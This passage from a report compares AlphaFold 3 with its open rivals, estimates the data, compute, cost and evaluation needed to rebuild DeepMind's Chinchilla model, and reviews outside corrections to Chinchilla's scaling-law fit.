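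Broader comparisons still favour AlphaFold 3. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery*, from May 2026, finds it better at predicting structures than Boltz-1 and its successor, Boltz-2. The Boltz models have features that AlphaFold 3 lacks, including an estimate of how strongly a drug will bind to its target. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* claims only that another open model, RosettaFold-3, narrows the gap with AlphaFold 3.

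In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released the training data and training code for OpenFold3 and described its model as competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule. In 2026 the OpenFold software page still listed full parity as a future goal, although it reported that the OpenFold3 preview had matched AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules.

AlQuraishi said the different abilities often compete, so improving one can damage another. Abramson and colleagues had seen the same thing while training AlphaFold 3. Some abilities started to decline while others were still improving, so DeepMind adjusted how often the model saw each type of data. Outsiders could read that this adjustment was necessary, but they still had to find the right balance for their own data.

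AlphaFold 3 shows that a public interface can leave most demand unmet. In the decision rule, A was low for academics who needed thousands of predictions and close to zero for drug companies. Releasing the weights raised A for academics but not for companies, and work on open versions continued with the companies' support. Better access might still not have stopped every project. OpenFold had rebuilt AlphaFold 2 even though its weights were public, because DeepMind had left out the training code and some of the data. But many other groups fine-tuned AlphaFold 2 instead of rebuilding it, and DeepMind's terms did not allow fine-tuning AlphaFold 3.

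### Cost, data and the detail of the paper

| Original | Access for outsiders | First close open model | Delay | Resources | Closest measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6 months | About 74 processor-years for the final version | 20:0 against professionals; no games against the original |
| Imagen | None | DeepFloyd IF, April 2023 | 11 months | Not known | FID of 6.66, against 7.27 |
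| Flamingo | None | OpenFlamingo, first version, March 2023 | 11 months | 64 processors for later versions | 89% of Flamingo-9B, by August 2023 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Website, ten predictions a day | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | About $17 million of computing for OpenFold3 | 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% |

Access does not explain the order, since the only model that outsiders could use was also the first to have an open equivalent. The amount of hardware needed doesn't explain it either. OpenFlamingo needed 64 processors and ELF OpenGo needed 2,000, yet OpenFlamingo took almost twice as long.

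The availability of the ingredients best fits the differences in how quickly these models were replicated. AlphaGo Zero generated its own data, and AlphaFold 3 relied heavily on a public archive. Google had trained Imagen partly on private images, and Flamingo needed private data and a private language model. But with only four cases, an unrelated factor would have a one-in-six chance of picking out the two fastest replications. Demand fits almost as well, because drug companies badly wanted an open AlphaFold 3, while Stable Diffusion had already satisfied most people who might have wanted Imagen.

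Differences in detail between the papers can't explain much here, because all four described their methods thoroughly. Each left gaps that outsiders had to fill by experiment, but none left out as much as OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

Cost has more effect on who succeeds. Pascutto's volunteers started within a week of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Facebook overtook them after a few months of work. Much of the delay, as with Meta's OPT-175B, came before a company with enough hardware decided to try.

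## What it takes to rebuild Chinchilla

A group rebuilding Chinchilla today would have most of the recipe but none of DeepMind's data or code. Nobody is known to have tried it at full size, so any estimate of the work and cost has to rest on DeepMind's paper and other developers' records of training similar models.

### The recipe and its gaps

Hoffmann and colleagues described Chinchilla largely by listing how it differs from Gopher, so anyone rebuilding it needs both papers. Both models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Chinchilla has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. Each layer runs 64 attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

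These dimensions don't quite add up to Chinchilla's reported size. Each layer has four attention matrices of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers and two feed-forward matrices of 8,192 × 32,768, and the model also stores a list of 8,192 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary:

80 × (4 × 8,192² + 2 × 8,192 × 32,768) + 32,000 × 8,192 ≈ 64.7 billion

The missing 5 billion parameters almost certainly come from Gopher's method of tracking each token's position in the text, which adds an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix to every layer and brings the total to 70.1 billion. Someone who read only the Chinchilla paper could easily build a slightly smaller model. Meta's largest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has the same number of layers, width and number of heads as Chinchilla, but it uses a method without the extra matrices and has 65.2 billion parameters.

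DeepMind was just as specific about the training settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, peaks at 1 × 10⁻⁴ and falls to a tenth of that by the end of training. The model processes 1.5 million tokens before each adjustment in the first half of training and 3 million in the second. The optimiser is AdamW, which overtook the older Adam only about 80% of the way through training in DeepMind's tests, so a developer who compared the two in a short trial would probably have chosen Adam.

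A replicator also has to choose the number of training tokens before starting, because the learning rate schedule depends on it. When DeepMind set the learning rate to decay over a run more than 25% longer than the actual one, the models were clearly worse.

The table sorts the gaps into three kinds. A gap is fillable if another paper or a public tool supplies the missing part, approximable if a replicator can find a substitute, though it may change the result, and unknowable if only DeepMind has the answer.

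| Part | What DeepMind published | What is missing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, width, heads, feed-forward size | Details left to the Gopher paper | Fillable |
| Training settings | Optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number formats | Details left to the Gopher paper | Fillable |
| Training code | Names of the public libraries, JAX and Haiku | The code itself | Fillable with other public code |
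| Tokenizer | Type, 32,000 entries, one change from Gopher's | The list of entries | Approximable |
| Training data | Six sources, their sizes and proportions | The text | Approximable, with most difficulty for books |
| Order of the data | Nothing | The sequence of training batches | Unknowable |
| Failures | Nothing | Crashes, restarts and changes during the run | Unknowable |
| Weights | Nothing | The 70 billion trained values | Unknowable |

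The details of Chinchilla that can't be known aren't needed to build a good model, but without them it is hard to explain why a replica scores slightly above or below the original.

### Finding 1.4 trillion tokens

DeepMind took 45% of Chinchilla's training text from MassiveWeb, its own collection of web pages, and 10% from C4, a public one. News supplied another 10%, computer code 4% and Wikipedia 1%. The remaining 30%, about 420 billion tokens, came from books.

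Replacing the web pages is fairly easy. Dolma, the public dataset behind the first OLMo models, has about 2 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and a newer public dataset called TxT360 has 4.8 trillion. But Dolma has only 5.2 billion tokens of books, and the book collection in TxT360 has 2.6 billion. Both book collections come from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly too old to be under copyright.

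Meta had more books for LLaMA, but only 85 gigabytes, compared with DeepMind's 2.1 terabytes. By Touvron and colleagues' figures, Meta's books contain roughly 28 billion tokens of distinct text, so a replicator who wanted 420 billion tokens from them would have to repeat every book about 15 times. DeepMind used only three-quarters of its book collection and repeated none of it. Its scaling experiments never repeated data either, so they don't show what effect so much repetition would have. Part of Meta's collection, a dataset called Books3, is also harder to get now because its host took it down in 2023 after a copyright complaint.

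A replicator could license books or replace some of them with academic papers and more web text. The second option is cheaper, but a lack of books may have lowered LLaMA's MMLU score.

Developers also need to clean the raw text before training, removing unsuitable pages, personal information and duplicates. Zhang and colleagues found so many duplicates in the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset, that they advised later users to clean it again. They also left out parts that seemed to make training less stable in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Cottier estimated that the lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks, with a 90% range of one to ten weeks. The tools behind Dolma and TxT360 are now public, so a new project could avoid much of that delay.

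### Software that splits the work

A model of Chinchilla's size doesn't fit on one processor during training. A common setup needs 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, a more precise copy of them, the gradients used to update them and the optimiser's records. For 70 billion parameters, that comes to 1.1 terabytes. Holding all this takes at least 14 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for the text being processed.

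Training software can divide the work by splitting each matrix across several processors, placing different layers on different processors, or giving several copies of the model different text and combining the resulting updates. Black and colleagues used all three methods for GPT-NeoX-20B. They split each matrix in two and the stack of layers into four, so each copy of the model occupied eight processors in one server. They trained 12 copies at once on 96 processors.

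Engineers have to make all this work without errors and without leaving processors idle for long. Much of the necessary code is publicly available in Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA released in 2019 and later improved for larger models. OPT-175B, BLOOM, Jurassic-1 and GPT-NeoX-20B relied on it. *ALLaM* (2024), which describes a family of models for Arabic and English, adapted Megatron-LM and reached 135 to 167 trillion operations a second on each A100 processor, or 43% to 54% of the maximum.

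Gokaslan told Shevlane that with the Megatron code and enough money, a high-school student could train a model like GPT-2. That was probably too optimistic for much larger models. Sid Black of EleutherAI told Cottier that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, were frustrating and slow to adapt, though he was glad to have them. EleutherAI released its own version, which later developers used to train other open models, according to *LLM360* (2023).

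Cottier estimated that public code for training GPT-3 would have brought forward EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (90% range: one to six months) but Meta's OPT-175B by only two weeks (one to six weeks). Meta had more experienced engineers, while most of EleutherAI's contributors worked part-time. Published code therefore helps most when a team is short of skilled engineers. A group rebuilding Chinchilla would already have much of this benefit, even though DeepMind never released its own code.

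Published training settings save compute as well as time. Cottier estimated that they reduce the compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3 by 8%, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%, because the replicator can skip many trial runs. Black and colleagues lacked the resources to test different settings on a 20-billion-parameter model, so they chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for two sizes of GPT-3. Their paper lists this rate as 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ in a table but ten times lower in the text. The table must be right, since both of OpenAI's values were close to 10⁻⁴, and readers can check EleutherAI's code. If the Chinchilla paper contained a similar error, a replicator might discover it only after an expensive training run failed.

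### Compute and rental cost

The final training run would take about 5.9 × 10²³ operations by the usual approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues' more detailed method gives about 5.7 × 10²³, assuming that Chinchilla processed text in passages of 2,048 tokens, as Gopher did. The difference is too small to affect the budget.

An H100, a processor that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in the number format developers usually use for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other processors. At 40% of the maximum, the run would take

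5.9 × 10²³ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.49 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 413,000 processor-hours

A cluster of 1,024 H100s could finish in about 17 days if nothing went wrong.

This method can be checked against LLaMA, whose largest model took 1,022,362 A100 hours to train. The A100, the generation before the H100, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. The same calculation at 40% of that maximum predicts 1.22 million hours, about 19% too many, because Meta used more of its processors' capacity. The reported hours imply about 48%, and *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46%.

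OPT-175B's training was less efficient. If Meta trained it on the planned 300 billion tokens, and took the 34 days on 992 A100s that Touvron and colleagues assumed, the processors averaged about 35% of their peak speed. A figure of 40% is between those for the two models, and allows for H100s being harder to keep busy, since NVIDIA increased their calculating speed more than their memory speed.

Rental prices depend on the supplier, the length of the contract and demand. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the final run would cost about $1.2 million, and each $1 change in the hourly price would change that total by $413,000. At the same $3 price, Cottier's 8% would come to about $100,000, with a range of roughly $12,000 to $250,000.

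### Failures during training

The calculation above assumes that nothing breaks during training. Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, and Zhang and colleagues summarised the problems in their paper. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the software restarted the run automatically at least another 70 times.

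Training itself also went wrong at times, when the loss rose sharply instead of falling. The engineers usually went back to a copy of the model saved before the rise and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Early in training they tightened the limit on the size of each adjustment, which helped. A recipe published in advance could not have included these changes.

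The table estimates how often a Chinchilla rebuild would stop if its hardware failed as often per processor-hour as in three earlier runs. Most figures come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of training methods, and the weekly rate for BLOOM comes from the paper *BLOOM*.

| Training run | Processors | Reported problems | Processor-hours per problem | Expected in 413,000 hours |
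|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 A100s | More than 40 interruptions in two weeks | 8,300 | 50 |
| BLOOM | 384 A100s | 1–2 processor failures a week | 32,000–65,000 | 6–13 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 466 interruptions in 54 days | 46,000 | 9 |

The comparison is rough because the three teams counted different things, but it suggests a careful team would face around ten interruptions and an unlucky one about fifty. With each interruption, the team would lose the work done since the last saved copy and spend time finding the faulty machine.

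Newer projects have learned to limit these losses. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes stricter inspections of memory and network parts, after which hardware failures came four days apart on average and the cluster was available more than 99% of the time each week. New clusters can still cause trouble. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on one that had not yet entered regular service, where the team had to submit a new job by hand whenever an error stopped the run. The team expected its 40-billion-parameter model to take about 215 days to train.

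DeepMind had trained Gopher before Chinchilla, so its engineers had already run into many of these problems at scale. A team without that experience would have to learn from other developers' logs or its own mistakes.

### The cost of the whole project

A project usually uses far more compute than its final training run. EleutherAI's *Pythia* (2023), for example, presents eight language models built for research. Training one of each size took 136,070 A100-hours, but the project used 544,280 because the team trained the whole set on two versions of the data and then had to train both sets again.

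The final training runs for LLaMA's four model sizes took 1.77 million A100-hours in total. Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used 2,048 A100s for about five months, or up to 7.5 million A100-hours. Their energy estimate for the whole project implies about 6 million, which is still 3.4 times the total for the final runs.

A Chinchilla rebuild should need fewer experiments because DeepMind has already chosen the settings. Test runs also take little compute compared with the final one. DeepMind estimates that a compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters needs 1.23 × 10²² operations, or about 8,600 H100-hours at 40% utilization, which is 2% of the final run. The low estimate below adds 50% to the final run's compute for tests and failures, while the high estimate uses LLaMA's ratio.

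| Cost | Basis | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 413,000 hours at $3 | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Tests, failures and repeats | 0.5 to 2.4 times the final run | $0.6m | $3.0m |
| Staff | 7 to 14 people for five months at $300,000 a year each | $0.9m | $1.8m |
| Data processing and storage | Rough allowance | $0.1m | $0.5m |
| Total | | $2.8m | $6.5m |

The hourly price, salaries and data allowance are assumptions, though the higher staff number matches the LLaMA paper, which has 14 authors. The total leaves out book licences, which could cost more than everything else if publishers demanded high fees. It also assumes the team can find experienced engineers. A university with a $5 million grant might have more trouble hiring them than renting the processors.

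### Checking a replica without the original

Even after finishing the training run, a replicator couldn't be sure that the new model was equivalent to Chinchilla. Meta's researchers ran the same tests on OPT and GPT-3 through GPT-3's API, but Chinchilla has no API. A replicator can only compare the new model's scores with those in the paper, and scores depend on more than a model's quality.

The way researchers score multiple-choice tests also affects the results. They often count the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Long answers tend to get lower probabilities, so many researchers adjust for length, but in different ways. On most of these tests, Touvron and colleagues divided by the number of characters. For the first OLMo models, *OLMo* reports dividing by the number of tokens on some tests, using another correction on others and making no adjustment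 on the rest.

The way a benchmark is run can affect scores more than the differences between models do. In 2023 Hugging Face compared three programs for running the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third, which compared the probabilities of whole answers instead of those of the letters A to D.

Another problem is contamination, because Chinchilla's scores on text prediction may partly reflect memorized test passages. A replica trained on the Pile could have inflated scores for the same reason, since DeepMind used parts of the Pile as a test.

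Even a perfect repeat of the recipe would give slightly different scores, because each run starts from random values and may process the text in a different order. DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once, citing the cost, so nobody knows how much its scores would vary between runs. The OLMo researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on AMD processors and once on NVIDIA processors, and the results were nearly identical after 2 trillion tokens. That is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, using models a tenth of Chinchilla's size.

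### A test for success

Hoffmann and colleagues published two tables that could serve as a target. One gives Chinchilla's accuracy on all 57 subjects of MMLU. The other gives its results on 19 parts of the Pile in bits per byte, which measures how much information someone would need to reconstruct the text with the help of the model's predictions. A lower number is better:

bits per byte = (average loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

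This allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, which loss per token does not. For example, Black and colleagues' tokenizer split a sample of the Pile into about 10% fewer tokens than GPT-2's did, so its tokens were longer and harder to predict on average.

A reasonable test would have four steps:

1. Before training, remove every document that overlaps with the MMLU questions or the Pile's test passages, and publish the method of removal.
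2. Train three 10-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data. This would cost about 6% as much compute as the final run and give a first estimate of normal variation.
3. Measure the full-size model on the Pile. It passes if it comes within 2% of Chinchilla's bits per byte on at least 15 of the 19 parts.
4. Measure it on MMLU with five worked examples per question, as DeepMind did. It passes if its average is within 2 points of 67.6% and its average in each of four subject groups is within 3 points of Chinchilla's.

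The margins are judgement calls, and the team should widen them if the small models vary more than expected. A 2% margin on the Pile is still strict enough to fail a model no better than Gopher, since Chinchilla beat Gopher by at least 2.7% on every part and by 4.2% on the median part. The four permitted misses allow for the substitute data, or for parts such as Books3 that the team may be unable to obtain.

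LLaMA-65B would fail the MMLU step. Its average is about 4 points below Chinchilla's, and it trails by 6.4 points in the social sciences but only 1.8 in the humanities. Llama 2's average of 68.9% would fall within the margin, although Meta trained it on more text and with a different recipe. A replica therefore has to pass the Pile test as well. A score far above Chinchilla's should also count as a failure, because the team would have built a better model instead of a copy.

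A model that passed would predict text and answer exam questions about as well as Chinchilla. It might still make different mistakes or produce toxic text more often. DeepMind published some results on toxicity and gender bias, but they cover few of the ways two models can differ.

### What fully open projects now supply

Researchers who want a model of Chinchilla's size no longer need to fill all these gaps. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe K2 Diamond, a fully open model with 65 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, it took about 7% less compute to train than Chinchilla. They report that it outperformed LLaMA-65B and roughly matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

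The K2 team released the training code, settings, logs and exact sequence of training text. They also released 140 copies of the model saved at different points in training, with the corresponding text. With these, outsiders can trace when an ability appeared and what text the model had been trained on by then, which they can't do even approximately for Chinchilla.

The release also includes a record of two failures, when K2 Diamond's loss rose sharply during training. Both times, the engineers let the model train a little longer before going back to an earlier copy, and they published the damaged versions so that others could study what had happened. A team facing a similar problem could compare its own run with theirs.

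The OLMo researchers released enough for others to reconstruct every batch of training text. The LLM360 project later released *K2-V2* (2025), a newer open model designed to reason better. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium also published the training data and code for OpenFold3, a biology model.

Training a large model would still be expensive. By the method used above, repeating K2 Diamond would take about 380,000 H100-hours. But the team would know exactly which data to use, could compare its loss with the original's throughout the run, and could test both models with the same program. If something went wrong, the team could find out within days instead of after the final evaluation.

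### A 2026 model without a technical paper

Rebuilding a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra would be much harder. OpenAI has not published its number of parameters or training tokens, so outsiders can't do the compute calculation. They would also have to work out the architecture, data mixture and training settings.

Such unknowns multiply quickly. Suppose a team has narrowed five design choices to three options each, which leaves 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Testing them all on compute-optimal models with 1 billion parameters would take about 21,000 H100-hours, or 5% of a Chinchilla run. If the choices interacted differently in larger models and the team had to test them at 10 billion parameters, it would need 2.1 million hours, five times as much as the Chinchilla run. In practice, researchers wouldn't test every combination, but without a paper they have to guess which ones to skip.

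Recent models also go through a long second stage of training, in which the developer rewards them for solving problems or completing tasks with software tools. Anyone replicating one of these models would need thousands of suitable tasks, programs in which the model can attempt them, and a reliable way to score the results. Chinchilla's recipe doesn't include this stage, and the open tools for splitting a model across processors don't supply the tasks.

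Checking the result would also be harder. Chinchilla's paper has tables of scores to compare against, but outsiders know GPT-6.1 Astra mainly through descriptions of what it did wrong. A replica of the unreleased OpenAI model that worked on mathematics would be easier to check, since its developer could try it on the same problems. That test became less reliable once OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts, because any model trained since then may have been trained on the answers.

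## Checking Chinchilla's scaling law without the model

Rebuilding Chinchilla would cost millions of dollars, but anyone with the paper and a laptop can check much of the reasoning behind its design. DeepMind chose the model's size by extrapolating from more than 400 smaller training runs. It plotted many of the results in the paper, and outsiders have recovered the underlying numbers from one of the plots. Others have tested the conclusion by training small models.

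### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to find out how the best model size grows with training compute. Each gives an exponent a in the relationship

best number of parameters ∝ C^a

where C is the training compute. If a is 0.5, a developer with 100 times the compute should build a model 10 times as large and train it on 10 times as much text. With the 0.73 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020, the model should be about 29 times as large.

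For the first method, DeepMind trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. It trained each size four times, with the longest run using 16 times as much text as the shortest. It then found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50.

The second method fixes the compute in advance. DeepMind chose nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, with larger models trained on less text. At each budget, the loss fell as model size increased, then rose again when the models became too large. DeepMind fitted a parabola to each set of results and took its lowest point as the best size. Across the budgets, the best size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49.

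The third method was to fit a single formula to the final losses from both sets of experiments and use it to calculate the best model size, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

The exponents are almost the same, but Gopher's budget was 192 times the largest budget in the second method, 3 × 10²¹ operations. Extrapolating that far turns small differences in the exponents into large differences in model size. At Gopher's budget, the first method gives an optimal size of 67 billion parameters, the second a little over 60 billion and the third 40 billion. DeepMind built Chinchilla at the top of this range, with 70 billion parameters. Its results showed that this was a much better choice than Gopher's 280 billion, but not whether 40 billion would have been better still.

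### The formula and a worked example

The formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. DeepMind published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the training term is 0.25, so more text would have helped much more than more parameters. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the size term to 0.08, but its longer training cuts the training term to 0.16, so the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94.

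To find the best size for a given budget, replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown, and find the N with the lowest loss. The answer is

N = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The published values give a ≈ 0.4516 and G ≈ 1.345. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations,

N ≈ 1.345 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.4516 ≈ 32 billion parameters

D ≈ 9.6 × 10²² ÷ (32 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 trillion tokens

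That is about 93 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The result also doesn't match the paper's figure for this method, which puts the best size at 40 billion parameters. Readers could therefore have noticed in 2022, using only a calculator, that something was wrong. The same check shows a harmless error in a table of predictions, where the compute listed for a model with 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens is a tenth of the correct value.

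### How outsiders recovered the data

Epoch AI published a fuller check, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), in April 2024. The group started from a plot that shows each training run as a dot, whose position gives the model's size and training compute and whose colour gives the final loss. They converted the PDF to SVG, a format that stores a drawing as text, and wrote a program to read every dot's coordinates and colour.

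The colour scale has only 256 shades, so the recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01. The axis for model size has no tick marks, so the group had to assume that each label was centred on its value. The group recovered 245 runs and left five out of its main analysis because they had very little training text for their model size and unusually high losses. A blogger later extracted model and training sizes from the same plot without converting the file first (Shape of Code, *chinchilla scaling a replication using the pdf*, 2024).

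Besiroglu and colleagues then fitted DeepMind's formula to the remaining 240 runs. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table shows what each set of values gives for Gopher's budget.

| Values used | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as published | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
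| Besiroglu and colleagues' | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Rounding accounts for the difference between the first two rows. DeepMind left more precise values in comments in the paper's source file, which anyone can download. Because D is very large, rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the training term about 13% too big for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

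The remaining error came from the fitting. DeepMind's program adjusted the five values step by step and stopped once further steps brought too little improvement. It averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up, so each improvement looked hundreds of times smaller and the program stopped too early. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed this on Twitter after Epoch AI published the first version of its analysis. Epoch AI's researchers could also reproduce DeepMind's values by making the same mistake with the data points they had recovered, which is good evidence that those points are accurate.

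The mistake also explains a second oddity. DeepMind had reported an 80% confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent in its third method, which is implausibly narrow for about 400 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so narrowing theirs to match DeepMind's would take 50² times as many:

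240 × 50² = 600,000 training runs

DeepMind had estimated the interval by refitting the formula to random selections of its data. The program stopped early each time, so the values hardly moved from where they started and the answers were almost identical.

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02, which agrees with DeepMind's first two methods. Fixing the mistake therefore strengthened the paper's main conclusion. It also showed how uncertain that conclusion is for much larger models, since the corrected fit allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more.

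At Gopher's compute budget, the published formula recommends training a model with 32 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, that model's loss would be only 0.007 above the best possible, but loss falls so slowly at this scale that a developer could have reached the same loss with about 20% less compute. The recommended model is smaller than the optimal one and would have been cheaper to run, so a company with many users might still have saved money overall.

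Other researchers had relied on DeepMind's values for two years, although everything needed to find the error had been public since March 2022. As examples, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of running costs and carbon emissions, a popular blog post about running out of training data, and some of Epoch AI's own work.

### A flaw in the second method

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that in DeepMind's second method, the lowest point of the parabola is slightly off unless α and β are equal. When they differ, the method still gives the right exponent, but the model size it recommends is too high or too low at every budget. The error is only a few per cent with perfect data generated from DeepMind's formula.

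Results can be much worse in real experiments, for example if the model sizes tested are not centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues recovered data from a figure in Meta's Llama 3 paper, using the same technique as Epoch AI. The recommended amount of training text was about 60% higher with the parabolas than with the formula. Using the higher amount at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

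They also tried both methods on the recovered Chinchilla data. By the formula's estimate, following the parabolas' recommendation at Chinchilla's budget would waste 37.9% of the compute. The estimated waste fell to 12.5% after they removed unsuitable data. The three methods therefore agree less closely than their exponents suggest. Part of the gap may come from the recovered data, which is incomplete and less precise than DeepMind's original.

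### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with the 2020 study to its learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model. When they evaluated a run partway through, its learning rate was still high, so its loss was worse than it would have been with a shorter schedule. DeepMind showed that a schedule badly matched to the length of training raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the exponent.

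Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two public datasets. They began with a setup close to that of Kaplan and colleagues and changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent after each change.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
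|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out underestimates the compute by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest, which distorts the comparison between them. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, and some small models should have finished training before it ended.

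Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, the change DeepMind thought was essential, made little difference. In the last row, Porian and colleagues did not lower the learning rate and still got DeepMind's exponent. DeepMind was right about how to scale models but apparently wrong about the cause of the earlier study's error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives an explanation similar to DeepMind's, attributing the error to the use of results from unfinished training.

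These experiments are strong evidence about small models, but their largest budget was only 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 23,000 times less than Chinchilla's. The researchers also tuned their optimiser settings for 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased the results towards DeepMind's answer. They checked and concluded that this had little effect.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion with far less computing. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. These are a tiny part of a large model but can be most of a very small one. Pearce and Song applied the formula for Chinchilla's loss to models of the sizes in the 2020 study, also without counting the embeddings. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 they were trying to explain.

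They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Five models are very few, but the result fits the calculation. Porian and colleagues needed more corrections partly because they started from a different number. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and lowered it to 0.73 to allow for an unsuitable batch size.

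### Does the 20-to-1 ratio hold elsewhere?

An exponent of 0.5 means that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same as models grow, but it doesn't determine what that ratio is. In Porian and colleagues' final setup, the best ratio was 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese company DeepSeek that a lower ratio is better with higher-quality data.

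The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on how the text is split into tokens. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 1,308 models with up to about 7 billion parameters and varied the average length of a token. The best amount of text stayed near 60 bytes per parameter. A common tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token in English, so the best ratio would be about 13 tokens per parameter, or about 59 if each character were a token. These figures aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's because the researchers used different data and counted only the parameters in the main part of each model. Their fit also implies that the best number of bytes per parameter falls slowly as compute increases, by about a third between 10²⁰ operations and Gopher's budget.

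Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) checked DeepMind's parameter counts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. For all 50 models in one of the Chinchilla paper's tables, the listed size exceeds the standard calculation, by up to 15.2%. Counting five attention matrices in each layer instead of four gives the listed size for 44 of them. The fifth is probably the position-tracking matrix that Chinchilla and Gopher both use.

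Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula with each version of the parameter count and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. They then deliberately introduced larger errors. Multiplying every model's parameter count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding the same number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because the addition changed small models proportionally more. Leaving out the embeddings also affects small models most, which helps explain how the omission misled the 2020 study. But the analysis used Epoch AI's recovered data, so it can't show whether the ratio holds for other text or other model designs.

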